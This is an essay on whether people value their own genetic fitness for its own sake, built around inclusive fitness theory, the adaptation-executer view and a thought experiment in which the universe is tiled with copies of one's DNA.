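# Can an agent value its own reproduction for its own sake? The universe tiled with DNA and related thought experiments

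## What it means to value reproduction for its own sake

Biologists explain eyes, appetites and parental care by how they helped spread the genes behind them over many generations. Whether any person wants their genes to spread is a separate question about minds, and people who write on evolution and values disagree about the answer. In one thought experiment, someone offers to fill the universe with copies of your DNA and nothing else. It seems that a person who cared only about spreading their genes would have to accept. It is less obvious what a refusal would show, partly because "want" and "fitness" can each mean several things.

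### Wanting for its own sake

A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental value is something it wants only because it leads to something else it wants. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) gives the example of someone who wants to give their sister penicillin for her pneumonia because they want her to live. If they came to believe that penicillin would kill her, they would fight just as hard to keep it from her, but they would still want her to live. Her life is the terminal value, and the penicillin is an instrumental one.

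A value function describes how much each possible outcome matters to an agent, including how the agent trades one good against another. For example, a parent might turn down a promotion that would take away three evenings a week with the children, but accept it at double the salary. Those choices show a small part of the parent's value function. Yudkowsky's sketch, which uses the economists' term "utility function", gives each outcome a number, 1 if the sister lives and 0 if she dies. If she has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it, giving the drug has an expected value of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3, so the person gives it. The function assigns no number to penicillin itself, which affects the expected values only through the probabilities. New information about penicillin can therefore reverse what the person does without changing anything they value.

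This suggests a general way to tell whether an agent values something for its own sake or for its consequences, which is to ask whether the agent would still want it without those consequences. The test is hard to apply to oneself. Yudkowsky points out that English uses the word "want" for both kinds of value, that the two feel the same from inside, and that people have to work out their own terminal values by considering dilemmas, with plenty of room for error.

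The definition also leaves open where a terminal value came from. A wish for descendants could come from an inherited disposition, a religion, or a family's influence. It could even begin as a means to something else, such as support in old age, and later become an end in itself, as the desire for money sometimes does. In each case the value is terminal as long as the person now wants descendants for their own sake.

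### Inclusive genetic fitness

Natural selection tends to increase a quantity that includes an individual's effects on its relatives' reproduction as well as its own, because relatives carry copies of the same genes. In *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, W. D. Hamilton (1964) modeled relatives who affect one another's reproduction and found a quantity that plays the role ordinary Darwinian fitness plays in simpler models, which he named inclusive fitness. Writers on values usually call it inclusive genetic fitness, or IGF. It is an individual's genetic contribution to later generations through its own offspring and, weighted by relatedness, through its effects on relatives' offspring.

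The calculation has two steps. The first is to count the individual's own adult offspring, subtracting the part of that number due to help from others and adding back any offspring lost to harm from others. The second is to add the individual's effects on other people's reproduction, each multiplied by the individual's relatedness to them: one half for a full sibling, a quarter for a half-sibling, an eighth for a cousin. The first step prevents double counting. If your sister's babysitting allowed you to have one more child, that child counts as one half in her total and is left out of yours.

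The figure of one half for a sister counts only genetic variation within a reproducing population, as Yudkowsky (2007) explains in *Thou Art Godshatter*. Any two humans have nearly all their DNA in common, but where your genome differs from those of other people, your sister has a 50% chance of having the same variant. Chimpanzees share about 95% of a human's genes, by Yudkowsky's figure, but this does not make them close kin in the relevant sense.

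From this follows what biologists call Hamilton's rule. Selection favours a gene for helping a relative when

r × B > C

where r is the relatedness between helper and relative, B the number of extra offspring the relative has thanks to the help, and C the number the helper forgoes. Take someone who gives up having one child so that a full sibling can have three more than they otherwise would. The benefit is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which exceeds the cost of 1, so the sacrifice raises the helper's IGF. Counting genes directly gives the same verdict: a child carries half of a parent's genes and a niece or nephew about a quarter, so three nieces come to 0.75 against 0.5 for the child. With a half-sibling in place of the full one the benefit drops to 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, and the sacrifice no longer pays.

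J. B. S. Haldane had the idea of kin selection before Hamilton worked out the algebra. Khan, in *The genetical evolution of social behaviour*, repeats Haldane's quip that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins. Brothers share half their genes on average and cousins an eighth, so saving either group would exactly offset the loss of his own genes. For a net gain, he would have to save a third brother or a ninth cousin.

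The calculation of IGF doesn't include upbringing or affection. A child raised by strangers adds as much to its father's IGF as one he raises himself, provided that the two do equally well at surviving and having children. In the comments on *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (So8res, 2022), a LessWrong post, one commenter objected that a sperm donor cannot ensure that his children grow up well. Another, TekhneMakre, replied that this is true but that the donor has still raised his IGF by siring them. An adopted child unrelated to its adoptive parents adds nothing to their IGF, however much they love it.

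Biologists and philosophers can mean several things by "fitness", such as a count of copies or a share of the gene pool. The choice between these two matters a good deal to the tiled-universe thought experiment. Hamilton's version is enough to define the other terms.

According to Hamilton's abstract, species that fit his model should evolve so that each organism "appears to be attempting to maximize its inclusive fitness". The word "appears" is important because the model predicts only what behaviour selection will favour, not what, if anything, goes on in the organism's head. An ant that feeds its sisters can satisfy Hamilton's rule without wanting to maximize its inclusive fitness.

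### Three claims about a person

Arguments over whether people value their genetic fitness tend to slide between three claims.

- The maximiser claim: the person is a fitness maximiser, meaning an agent whose only terminal value is its inclusive genetic fitness.
- The partial-value claim: IGF is a partial terminal value of theirs, one among several, which the others can outweigh.
- The proxies-only claim: the person values proxies and does not value IGF. A proxy is something that went along with fitness in ancestral conditions and that people want in its own right, such as sex, food or the love of their children.

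The proxies-only claim means that a person does not care about IGF itself. It is compatible with their caring about things that may never have helped their ancestors reproduce, such as opera or justice.

A little notation shows where the claims part company. Write F for a person's IGF, P for everything else that matters to them in itself, and w for the weight they give to F, so that their value function is

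V = w × F + P

A crude model of an agent's values is the sum wR + P, where R is how much the agent reproduces, w is the weight it gives reproduction for its own sake, and P is the value it places on everything else. On the maximiser claim, the agent values only reproduction, so there is no P. On the partial-value claim, w is above zero and P is also present. On the proxies-only claim, w is zero, so only P remains.

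Suppose a healthy woman of thirty-five has two children and is deciding whether to have a third. She expects to love the child, but also to lose sleep, money and perhaps a job she likes. Leaving genes aside, she rates having a third child at −5 overall on her own scale. We assume the child would add 1 to her F and ignore, for now, its effects on the rest of the family.

If the proxies-only claim is true of her, the change in V is −5 and she stops at two. If she is a fitness maximiser, sleep, money and the job matter only so far as they affect how many descendants she and her relatives end up with. She therefore has the third child unless it would reduce the family's reproduction elsewhere by more than one child's worth, and then applies the same test to a fourth. She would also compare pregnancy with other ways to increase that number, such as donating eggs or paying for the childcare that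 would let her brother have three more children.

The partial-value claim predicts something in between, depending on w. If w is 2, a third child comes to 2 − 5 = −3 and she stops at two, as she would if she gave her genes no weight. If w is 8, it comes to 8 − 5 = +3 and she has the child. So a woman with a partial terminal value for IGF will sometimes have a third child she would otherwise have declined, and will sometimes still decline.

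So we can learn little from her decision alone. If she stops at two, knowing that she could have and support more, that is strong evidence against the maximiser claim but is consistent with both rival claims. If she has the third child, that is consistent with all three claims, since many people want another child simply to love it. To distinguish a small w from a w of zero, we would need a choice in which only the genes differ and everything in P stays the same, and such choices are rare in ordinary life.

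A creature that valued only reproduction would still eat if it knew that starving animals leave no offspring. This is Yudkowsky's answer to the objection, sometimes raised, that such a creature would neglect food and starve. Similarly, nobody needs a terminal value for opening car doors in order to get into a car. A fitness maximiser could therefore often behave much as we do. It would differ from us in what it did when food, sex or comfort no longer led to descendants. *Thou Art Godshatter* gives some examples. A fitness maximiser would have sex only to reproduce, stop eating sweets once they became harmful, and after menopause look after its grandchildren until it became a net drain on the family, and then kill itself.

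### Adaptation-executers

People argued against the maximiser claim before it spread on internet forums. In the 1980s, a number of anthropologists and behavioural ecologists studied human customs by counting children. Crook and Crook, for instance, asked whether Tibetans who married polyandrously (one wife, several husbands) left more or fewer offspring than those who did not. They took the central Darwinian prediction to be that people are trying, consciously or not, to optimise their reproductive success. Robin Dunbar suggested that one underlying rule, something like "maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity", might produce different customs in different circumstances.

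In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, Donald Symons (1990) called these researchers "adaptivists" and argued that they had misunderstood what natural selection produces. Selection builds mechanisms that each solved some problem in past environments. A taste for sugar is one such mechanism, whether or not sugar is now good for those who have it. Symons wrote that a brain governed by Dunbar's rule alone would be like a chess program consisting only of the rule "win", which would have no way to choose among the thirty or so moves open to it. He took the underlying argument from Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, and concluded that fitness maximising is "instantiated nowhere, neither in the design nor in the designer".

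Symons's example of tobacco shows why this matters. Among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest, about half the men and a third of the women smoked, which obviously harmed their health. The anthropologist R. C. Bailey knew of Efe who walked four and a half hours to a village, worked there for two hours and walked back the same day, all for enough tobacco and cannabis to last twelve hours. Men who smoked were poorer, and poorer men were less likely to obtain wives. An adaptivist has to look for a hidden reproductive advantage in this behavior. Symons saw no reason to expect one, since tobacco had only recently reached the Efe and acts on brain machinery that evolved without it.

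The chess comparison seems to me weaker than the use Symons makes of it.

A program can have any amount of machinery for judging positions and still have winning as its goal, which the machinery serves. So the comparison shows that a bare goal is not enough to act on, but not whether the goal is there. Yudkowsky agrees with Symons about actual humans but holds that a pure reproductive reasoner is possible in principle. A plainer observation near the end of Symons's essay does undermine the maximiser claim. Most people in industrial societies deliberately have far fewer children than they could, and they know it, because they can see couples of ordinary means who have very large families. This rules out the defence that people are maximisers who have got their facts wrong.

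In their 1992 chapter *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, as quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, Tooby and Cosmides wrote, "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." An adaptation-executer acts on evolved drives without computing what would raise its fitness. They reasoned that selection cannot adjust an individual organism's behaviour to suit a particular situation. The wiki entry gives the example that if taste buds tracked fitness, people with too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting.

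The idea reached a wider readership through Yudkowsky (2007), in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*. He compares an evolved drive to a Phillips screwdriver, which does not change shape to fit a flat-head screw, whatever its designer intended. He also claims that nobody bent on maximising their fitness would eat a cookie unless they were starving. That goes too far, since sharing a cookie might help someone attract a mate, but the general pattern is hard to dispute. People eat, have sex with contraception and listen to Bach without checking what any of it does for their genes. *Thou Art Godshatter* describes the outcome as selection's single criterion having broken into "a thousand shards of desire".

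Thomas Kwa explained in the discussion under So8res's post that people who study AI took up the question to learn whether a property selected for in a weak system will persist once the system is much more capable.

That discussion also shows how easily the three claims are confused. Shoshannah Tekofsky objected that she knew people, a small minority and mostly women, who made all their major life decisions around the number and quality of their offspring. She argued that waiting for a fitter partner, or having fewer children and giving each a better start, could be a sound reproductive strategy. Rob Bensinger asked whether it was. If having many poor children with few options left more descendants, he said, a real maximiser should be strongly tempted by that, not repelled. Tekofsky made her case at more length in *Deprecated: Some humans are fitness maximizers* (2022), then withdrew it, saying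 she had been using "optimizer" in a colloquial sense, together with an inner sense of optimising.

She was right to withdraw the maximiser claim, but some of the people she described may still want descendants for their own sake, among other things, as we would expect if the partial-value claim were true. Another commenter, James Payor, said that something like the "multitude of my descendants" was among his own values. A multitude of descendants is not quite the same as IGF, and he may be mistaken about why he wants it. But "adaptation-executer" describes how a mind works, and a mind that works that way could still have acquired a wish for descendants among its many other wishes.

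## The universe tiled with DNA, and what refusing it shows

In this thought experiment, someone who can keep the promise makes you an offer. If you accept, machines will spread out from Earth and turn all the matter they can ever reach into copies of your DNA. They will convert the Earth and everyone on it, including you, your family and your friends, and the people who might have lived later never will. No music, forests or conversation will remain, and nobody will be left to miss them. Your genome will have far more copies than any organism's genome has ever had. If you refuse, the world will go on as it would have anyway.

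People who write about AI call this "tiling" the universe, and their usual example is paperclips. It isn't clear who first used a person's DNA instead. *Parable of the two pandemics*, a very short story on LessWrong, comes close. Two microbiologists each want to maximise their own genetic fitness. One releases a virus that makes women pregnant with his children, and has hundreds of them before vaccines stop it. The other alters an obscure virus so that people who catch it pass on his DNA along with their own. Generations later, humanity builds an AI "to tile the universe with the genome they all shared", which by then includes his. The story is about how to achieve this outcome, and doesn't address whether anyone would want it. A joke in *twkaiser's shortform* comes nearer to that question. It suggests telling a machine to maximise the amount of human or similar DNA in the universe, as an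 example of how not to align AI. The joke depends on readers finding the result obviously bad.

### From the offer to a conclusion about you

The argument is short:

1. A fitness maximiser would accept the offer.
2. You would refuse it.
3. So you are not a fitness maximiser.

A maximiser would accept the offer, almost by definition. Losing music, friends and its own life matters to it only if the loss leaves it with fewer copies, and here it ends up with vastly more. *Thou Art Godshatter* imagines a maximiser that kills itself once it becomes a drain on its grandchildren, and such an agent would accept without hesitation. A maximiser would refuse for the time being if it thought that it could get still more copies by waiting, or that the offer was a trick. So we have to stipulate that the offer is genuine and final, and that the maximiser has no better plan. We also have to assume for now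 that lumps of DNA count as fitness at all, which is open to doubt.

The evidence that you would refuse is informal, mostly writers reporting their own reactions and expecting readers to share them. They are probably right about nearly everyone, but perhaps not everyone. In the comments under the LessWrong post *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, one participant thought it almost certain that somebody knows what inclusive genetic fitness (IGF) is and explicitly wants to maximise theirs. Such a person might sincerely accept the offer, and the argument wouldn't apply to them. It would still hold for everyone who refuses, but it can't establish that no human being is a maximiser.

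Small families already count heavily against the maximiser claim, but its defenders can look for a hidden reproductive advantage in having few children. Something like this happened in the comments under So8res's post, where Ben Pace suggested that a woman bent on maximising her fitness could have her eggs removed and pay other women to bear hundreds or more of her children. Shoshannah Tekofsky replied that the public might turn on such a woman and shun her children long after her death, so the scheme might not increase her fitness. That reply is reasonable for surrogacy, but it doesn't apply to the tiled universe, where no one is left to shun her descendants and the number of copies is fixed by the offer.

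This case adds to the evidence from family size by ruling out misunderstanding and disbelief as explanations for a refusal. A person who understands the offer, believes it and still says no must care about something other than their IGF. People may not be able to predict what they would really say, though, and that problem affects all the tests below.

### Soares's offers and TekhneMakre's revulsion

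Nate Soares, who posts as So8res, describes a different bargain, in which someone kills you now and rebuilds your atoms into an entity devoted to raising your IGF as effectively as those atoms allow. He asks whether you would consider this about the best deal you could ever get or find it abhorrent. A fitness maximiser ought to be delighted, because its replacement would never get tired or bored, or spend time on anything else.

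This bargain avoids one weakness of the tiled universe. Nobody can refuse it on the grounds that lumps of DNA aren't descendants, because the entity will pursue whatever IGF really consists of. However, it is less clear what you would give up by accepting. You would lose your life, but what happens to everyone else depends on how powerful the entity is and what use it has for them. One person might refuse because they don't want to die, another because they don't want to expose other people to the entity. A maximiser would have neither motive, so a person who refuses for either reason isn't a maximiser, though they may still give their genes some weight.

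Soares says he would jump at the chance to be killed and replaced by something that used his atoms to pursue his "CEV", short for coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what he would want if he knew more and thought more clearly. So death alone is not what puts him off. The comparison is useful but not quite fair, because he adds that he would expect this replacement to reconstitute him before long, and he might well not get his life back if his atoms went to his genes. A cleaner comparison would have him stay dead in both cases, with the atoms going either to his genes or to some cause he believes in, such as ending malaria. If he would die for the cause but not for the genes, we would know that he values the cause more and that fear of death had not decided the matter.

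Soares also asks about giving up something much smaller. Someone offers to remove your pleasure in beautiful scenery and moving works of art because it is an inefficient way to promote your fitness. They would replace it with a module that does the same job by mechanical reasoning, with more foresight than your evolved instincts. You would still settle in safe places with plenty of food. If you worry that potential mates will find you dull, they will make you just enough more attractive to compensate. Soares would refuse the operation, and doubts that you would accept it.

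One obvious reason to refuse, unrelated to beauty, is that a stranger's improvements to a working brain might make it worse. A commenter called the gears to ascension argued similarly that arbitrary edits to a person's taste in art would lower the fitness of that person's genes over the very long run, because lineages with more curiosity about complex things would outcompete the edited one. Strictly, this changes the thought experiment, since the module is supposed to do everything the enjoyment did. But people do bring ordinary caution to imaginary cases, and Soares himself concedes that no psychologically small tweak is likely to raise human fitness dramatically, because selection would probably have found it already. He gets better evidence by asking next whether your reasons for refusing come from counting your offspring and your relatives' offspring, or from an attachment to seeing things.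 Most people will recognise the attachment, whereas a maximiser would only be counting those offspring.

TekhneMakre reports a stronger reaction in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a 2023 LessWrong dialogue with Jacob, who had argued in *Evolution Solved Alignment* that humans are an evolutionary triumph. TekhneMakre lists several reasons to think that people aren't trying to maximise their IGF. One is that he would feel "revulsion, not desire" at a humanity made up only of copies of himself, and he imagines others would too. Another is that he is hoping and working for an end to the whole regime in which DNA copies multiply.

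Jacob had earlier suggested, as TekhneMakre recalls it, that evidence of this kind is weak or even circular. He objected that humans have multiplied enormously so far, and that counting a predicted future without human DNA against that record assumes the conclusion. TekhneMakre answered, "Our stated and felt intentions count as historical evidence about our intentions." This seems right, because a person's present revulsion is evidence about what they want now, and using it requires no forecast. Jacob's complaint has more force against a claim about how many copies of human genes there will eventually be.

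The evidence is also thin because it consists of one person's report and a guess about others, and the revulsion he reports could have several causes. If humanity were made up only of TekhneMakre's copies, he would lose everyone he ever loved and every stranger who might have surprised him. He could also have children only with people genetically identical to himself, which most of us would find repellent for separate reasons. A real maximiser would be tempted rather than repelled, as Rob Bensinger said of having many poor children. But someone who gave his genes moderate weight could also be revolted, if what he stood to lose mattered more to him. We might expect such a person to find the idea at least faintly attractive too, but TekhneMakre mentions no such attraction.

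### How much weight a refusal leaves room for

A surgeon who turns down ten times her salary because the job would mean never seeing her family still likes money. Likewise, a person can refuse a universe tiled with DNA and still value their genes, so the refusal is only weak evidence of indifference. In the comments under *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob's side of the debate made the related point that falling short of an almost unlimited maximum is not much of a failure. The most anyone could ever own is perhaps $100 trillion, yet nobody would say that a person with $100 billion had failed at being wealthy.

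Suppose that everything you care about apart from your genes is worth 100 to you now and would be worth 0 after the tiling. Suppose also that you and your relatives now amount to 10 copies of your genome, counting people rather than cells, and that the tiling would raise this to 10^40. A human genome weighs about six or seven picograms, so 10^40 of them would weigh about as much as eleven Earths. That is far less than all reachable matter, but the figure is enough to start with.

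The earlier formula, V = w × F + P, where w is the weight you give to copies, made value rise linearly with fitness, so the millionth copy was worth as much as the first. Few things people want work like that. We should therefore let the value of copies be w × f(n), where n is the number of copies and f determines how much each further copy adds. The table gives the result for three choices of f.

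| Value of n copies | Total value now | Total value after tiling | You refuse if |
|---|---|---|---|
| w × n | 100 + 10w | 10^40 × w | w is below about 10^-38 |
| w × log10(n) | 100 + w | 40w | w is below about 2.6 |
| w × min(n, 20)/20 | 100 + 0.5w | w | w is below 200 |

If value is linear in copies, a refusal means that w is practically zero. Take someone with a w of 1, who counts an extra copy as worth one hundredth of everything else in her life. In ordinary circumstances she would seem quite balanced. She might have a third child when she would otherwise have stopped at two, and she would still go to concerts. But she would accept the tiled universe at once, and she would give up everything for one chance in 10^37 of getting it. So someone with a partial terminal value that is linear in copies becomes close to a fitness maximiser once the numbers are large enough. Refusing the offer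 shows that a person is not like this.

If value grows with the logarithm of the number of copies, each tenfold increase is worth the same amount, w. Going from 10 copies to 100 adds as much as going from 10^39 to 10^40. A person who refuses could then value each tenfold increase at up to about 2.6, or one fortieth of everything else they care about. This weight is modest, but a person might well notice it when deciding whether to have children.

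The capped version describes someone who would like to have 20 copies and doesn't care about any beyond that. Many people who care about having descendants feel this way about them. They want some, perhaps many, but not 10^40. Let w be 199. The 10 copies this person already has are then worth 99.5 to them, and everything else they value is worth 100. The world as it stands is worth 199.5 and the tiled universe is worth 199, so they refuse. A person could therefore care about their genes about as much as they care about love, work, justice, food and their own survival combined, and still refuse the tiled universe.

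Making the tiling bigger doesn't help much. With 10^65 copies, which is nearer to what the reachable galaxies might supply, the linear threshold falls to about 10^-63 and the logarithmic one to about 1.6. The capped threshold stays at 200, because someone who has had enough after 20 copies gains nothing from more.

For such a person, Soares's operation on the enjoyment of sights can be more informative than the tiled universe. Suppose the enjoyment is worth 5 out of the 100 and, going a little beyond his terms, the module would raise the number of copies from 10 to 11. On the capped version, the extra copy is worth w/20, so a refusal now requires w to be below 100, half the earlier limit. On the logarithmic version, a refusal only requires w to be below about 121, so the tiled universe is still a much sharper test. Which offer is more informative depends on how quickly the value of extra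 copies falls off for the person, which we don't know in advance.

Someone who wants to conclude that people place no value at all on their genetic fitness therefore needs an argument other than the refusal. Most of what the tiled universe destroys has nothing to do with genes, so a refusal doesn't show what people would choose if those other things weren't at stake. *A lot of people want kids*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, comes close to this conclusion. It says that most humans don't care about genetic fitness at all "in the deep sense", though a handful may care about it a little. Its main reason comes from a different kind of test, in which it says parents would happily let their children swap DNA for some healthier substitute.

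### Tiling only the empty galaxies

We can remove most of those considerations by changing the offer. Suppose the machines will touch only galaxies that are lifeless and would otherwise stay lifeless for ever. No future civilisation will want the matter, and nobody will see the result. Your life, the Earth and everything you love will carry on as before. Would you like the machines to fill those galaxies with copies of your DNA, would you rather they left the galaxies alone, or do you not mind?

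Everything other than copies is now worth 100 whichever you choose, so it cancels out. The tiling adds about 10^40 × w on the linear version, 39w on the logarithmic one and 0.5w on the capped one. All three gains are positive if w is positive, however small w is. So anyone who gives copies of their genome any weight should want the empty galaxies tiled, unless they already have as many copies as they care to have. With a cap of 8 instead of 20, someone with 10 copies would gain nothing.

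We therefore learn more from a person who truly doesn't mind either way than from the person who refused to give up the world. On the capped version, that refusal was compatible with any weight up to 200. Indifference to the empty galaxies means either that w is zero or that the person already has enough copies. To decide between these, we would have to ask about people who have no living relatives, or about losing existing copies, which would require a way to take away a family's genes without taking away the family.

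A rough calculation illustrates the difference. Suppose you initially think a certain woman is equally likely to hold a partial terminal value for her IGF or to value only proxies. If she values only proxies, she is certain to refuse the original offer. If she holds the partial value, suppose she refuses with a probability of 0.8, since one person in five might value copies linearly and accept. Her refusal then lowers the probability that she holds the partial value from 50% to 44%. Now suppose she is indifferent to the empty galaxies, and that this indifference has a probability of 0.7 if she values only proxies and 0.25 if she holds the partial value. Starting again from 50%, the probability falls to about 26%. These inputs are guesses, and someone who thinks most partial valuers are easily sated would get a smaller drop. But the guesses would have to be rather odd for her refusal to be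 stronger evidence than her indifference.

Neither Soares nor TekhneMakre reports a reaction to an offer that involves no loss. Their cases all involve losing something, whether a life, a pleasure or the rest of humanity, so their answers are much better evidence against the maximiser claim than for a weight of zero.

Even without a cost, other feelings can get into the answer. Many people find the thought of endless repetition ugly. If the monotony of the tiled galaxies is worth −1 to someone, and they value copies in the capped way with a w of 1, the tiling comes to 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and they will say no, although they do care about their genes a little. This is easy to correct. Ask them to choose between filling the galaxies with their own DNA and filling them with a stranger's. The monotony is the same in both cases, so it drops out, and what remains is the 0.5. (The choice turns on the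 small part of the genome in which the two of you differ.)

The choice between your own DNA and a stranger's also has a weakness, because it may not show whether people value reproduction. Someone who picks their own DNA, but would be just as pleased to have the galaxies spell out their signature, wants to be commemorated rather than to reproduce. Others might pick the stranger's because picking their own seems vain. Asking about the signature as well, and letting people answer in private, would help.

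Someone who cares a great deal about what happens nearby may also be indifferent to the DNA because it fills galaxies that nobody will ever visit. To check, we could ask whether they would like those galaxies to contain billions of happy people instead of nothing. If they are indifferent to that as well, their indifference to the DNA is weak evidence about how they value their genes, because they may just not care about things that far away. If they warmly favour the happy people but not the DNA, their indifference is much better evidence that they don't value spreading their genes for its own sake. They might still want living descendants and see no point in bare molecules, so the DNA would have to be in whatever form they think counts.

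### Does the case prove too much?

Many people would also refuse a universe tiled with pleasure, in which all reachable matter becomes tiny minds that feel only bliss, forever. Most would surely refuse one tiled with copies of a single perfect painting. Yet these people enjoy pleasure for its own sake, and some of them love paintings. If refusing the DNA shows that they don't value their genes, then refusing the other two seems to show that they don't value pleasure or art, and the same reasoning could be used to show that nobody values anything.

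TurnTrout raised a similar suspicion about a related argument in the comments under Soares's post. Soares, worried about a powerful optimiser whose goals differ slightly from ours, had written that optima often lie at extremes, and that concepts which agree in ordinary life tend to diverge there. TurnTrout asked whether this proves too much, and imagined a copy of himself that was identical except that it also valued coffee at $40 a month. Would he and the copy be at odds in any future where one of them "starts really optimizing"? That seems unlikely, because the copy wants only some coffee and would resist anyone who tried to turn the oceans into it.

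The objection works against anyone who infers from a refusal that the person puts no weight on their genes. The coffee-drinking copy would refuse a universe of coffee and still pay its $40 every month. It does value coffee, but that value reaches its limit early, as the capped row of the table allows.

The objection has no force against the original three-line argument. Turning down the universe of bliss does show that you are not a pleasure maximiser, meaning someone whose only terminal value is pleasure, and turning down the universe of paintings shows that you don't live for that painting alone. Both conclusions are true of nearly everyone. The DNA case likewise shows that your genes are not the only thing you want for its own sake, and it seems to prove too much only if we expected it to prove more than this.

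The version in which nothing is sacrificed can also show whether people treat different goods differently, which the version with a sacrifice cannot. Many of the people who refused the universe of bliss would accept an offer to fill only the empty galaxies with bliss, because they think more happiness is better when it displaces nothing else. If the same people are indifferent to filling those galaxies with their DNA, they are treating their genes differently from something they uncontroversially value, and the objection no longer applies to them.

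The painting shows a limit of this reply. Someone who loves it might be as indifferent to 10^40 copies in places where nobody will look at them as they are to the DNA, because they only want there to be one. They would still be very upset if someone burned it. A person could likewise want their family line to continue without caring how large it gets, and they would give the same answer about the empty galaxies as someone who didn't care about their genes at all.

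## Copies, descendants, share or information: what exactly would be valued

An agent that cared only about IGF in Hamilton's sense would refuse the tiled universe as firmly as anyone else, although the argument assumes that a fitness maximiser would accept it. Hamilton counted adult offspring, and a lump of DNA never grows up or has children. Once the machines have finished, none of the agent's relatives is alive and no more will be born, so its contribution to later generations is zero.

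The argument fails unless we specify what the maximiser is counting. There are at least five candidates, and which futures are good depends on which one we choose.

### Five quantities

The simplest candidate is the number of DNA molecules with your sequence. Roughly three trillion of an adult's cells have a nucleus, and the DNA in those nuclei weighs about 20 grams. Seventy kilograms of pure DNA would therefore contain about 3,500 times as many copies as a 70-kilogram person does. An agent that wanted as many of these molecules as possible would find the tiled universe ideal.

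The unit we count also affects what we can infer from a refusal. The earlier calculation had the number of copies rising from 10 to 10^40, but it counted people before the tiling and molecules after it. If we count molecules throughout, your family starts with about 3 × 10^13, and someone who values copies logarithmically can refuse with a weight of up to about 3.8 rather than 2.6. If we count people throughout, the number falls from 10 to 0, and a refusal is compatible with any weight.

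The number of living descendants, weighted by relatedness, comes closer to Hamilton's quantity. On this measure, a clone counts as one and a child as half. Gene share is the fraction of a population's gene pool that your genes make up. It can rise without your having more descendants if other people have fewer.

Someone might instead value the information in their genome, whether it is in DNA or on a disk. A human genome, counting the sets from both parents, takes up about 1.5 gigabytes uncompressed, so a four-terabyte drive holds more than 2,500 copies. An agent that valued every additional copy equally would buy drives instead of raising children. People who have had their genomes sequenced don't seem to do this, although it would cost them little, and what people do is better evidence than what they imagine they would refuse. But this evidence only concerns stored files, and someone could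 value the information only while it is helping to build and run an organism.

The last candidate is the survival of a lineage over very long periods. In the comments under So8res's post, the gears to ascension argued that the goal is to maximise the genes that a significant fraction of organisms will still share in the arbitrarily far future, rather than to have as many children as possible. Exploiting loopholes in egg-donation limits would then be a poor strategy, because it damages the cooperation that a group needs to last. TekhneMakre replied that he was happy to aim at this, but that it departs from what selection promotes. The goal is also very hard to test, since almost any decent behaviour might help a lineage to survive for ten billion years.

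To compare the candidates, suppose you belong to a family of 30 people who between them amount to 10 copies of your genome. Consider four futures:

- Inert DNA: the tiled universe as originally offered.
- Living clones: the machines fill the reachable galaxies with living people who all have your genome, and nobody else is left.
- Uploads: all of humanity, including your relatives, moves into computers and multiplies a thousandfold. Each software person has a digital genome and passes on a mixture to its children, but no DNA remains.
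- Only family: everyone unrelated to you dies, and the 30 of you carry on.

In the table 1 is best, and software people don't count as living.

| What the agent counts | Inert DNA | Living clones | Uploads | Only family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA molecules | 1 | 2 | 4 (none) | 3 (no change) |
| Living descendants, weighted by relatedness | 3= (none) | 1 | 3= (none) | 2 (no change) |
| Gene share | 4 (no gene pool) | 1 (all of it) | 3 (no change) | 2 (a third) |
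| Information in any medium | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 (no change) |
| Long survival of the lineage | 4 (it ends) | 1 | 2 | 3 (30 people, alone) |

Some of these ranks depend on further choices. If software people count as living, the uploads move up to second place in the row for descendants. The uploads' share is "no change" only if digital genomes make up a gene pool. The clones might also do worse on survival than the table shows, since a disease that could kill one of them could kill them all, though the distances between galaxies would limit its spread.

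Inert DNA comes first in two rows and last in the other three. The living clones come first or second in every row, and a maximiser of any of the five quantities would prefer them to the present world. So we can repair the argument by offering living clones instead of bare DNA.

This repair, however, makes people's refusal harder to predict than it was for bare DNA. We can easily predict that people will refuse a universe of dead molecules, partly because nobody is alive in it. A universe of clones would contain an enormous number of people with friends, jokes and perhaps music. Most of us would probably still refuse, because everyone we know would have to die for it. TekhneMakre reports revulsion at a similar case, a humanity made up of his own copies. But some of those who accepted would do so for the sake of the people rather than the genome.

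### Number against share

An agent might have to choose between a future with 10 descendants in a population of 1,000 (1%) and one with 100 descendants in a population of 1,000,000 (0.01%). It would prefer the larger population if it wanted as many descendants as possible, and the smaller one if it wanted its descendants to make up the largest share of the population.

In ordinary life these two agents would nearly always agree, because share is your number divided by the total, and one family hardly affects the total. A commenter under *Thoughts on Evo-Bio Math and Mesa-Optimization*, a post that asks whether selection goes by relative fitness, notes that the original derivations of natural selection use absolute fitness. When the population size is constant, relative fitness is just absolute fitness rescaled. TekhneMakre makes a similar point under So8res's post, saying that selection promotes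 share and that counting descendants is a reasonable approximation to it, but less accurate the more your actions can change the total population.

Suppose a researcher could release a vaccine that would raise the world's population by 5% and the number of her own descendants by 2.5%. She has a reason to release it if she values the number of her descendants, but a reason to withhold it if she values their share of the population, which would fall by about 2.4%. Halving everybody else's families would raise that share as much as doubling her own. People who say they want many descendants don't usually talk as if strangers' children were a loss to them, so if they value anything genetic, it is more likely to be number than share.

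If you value your share of the gene pool, you can also refuse the universe of clones while still giving reproduction a large weight, because a share can't exceed 100%. Let everything else you care about be worth 100, as before, and let w now be the value of making up the entire gene pool, with smaller shares valued in proportion. Ten copies among eight billion people is a share of about one in 800 million, which is worth practically nothing at any ordinary w. The universe of clones would be worth w, so you refuse if w is below about 100. You can therefore refuse even if you value making up the entire gene pool almost as much as everything else combined, whereas when value was linear in the number of copies, refusing required a weight of practically zero.

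With a w of 99, one more child, who adds half a copy, would be worth about six billionths of a unit to such a person, so she would plan her family exactly as if she gave her genes no weight. Neither the size of her family nor her refusal of the clones could reveal that she values her genes, though her feelings about disasters that spare her relatives might.

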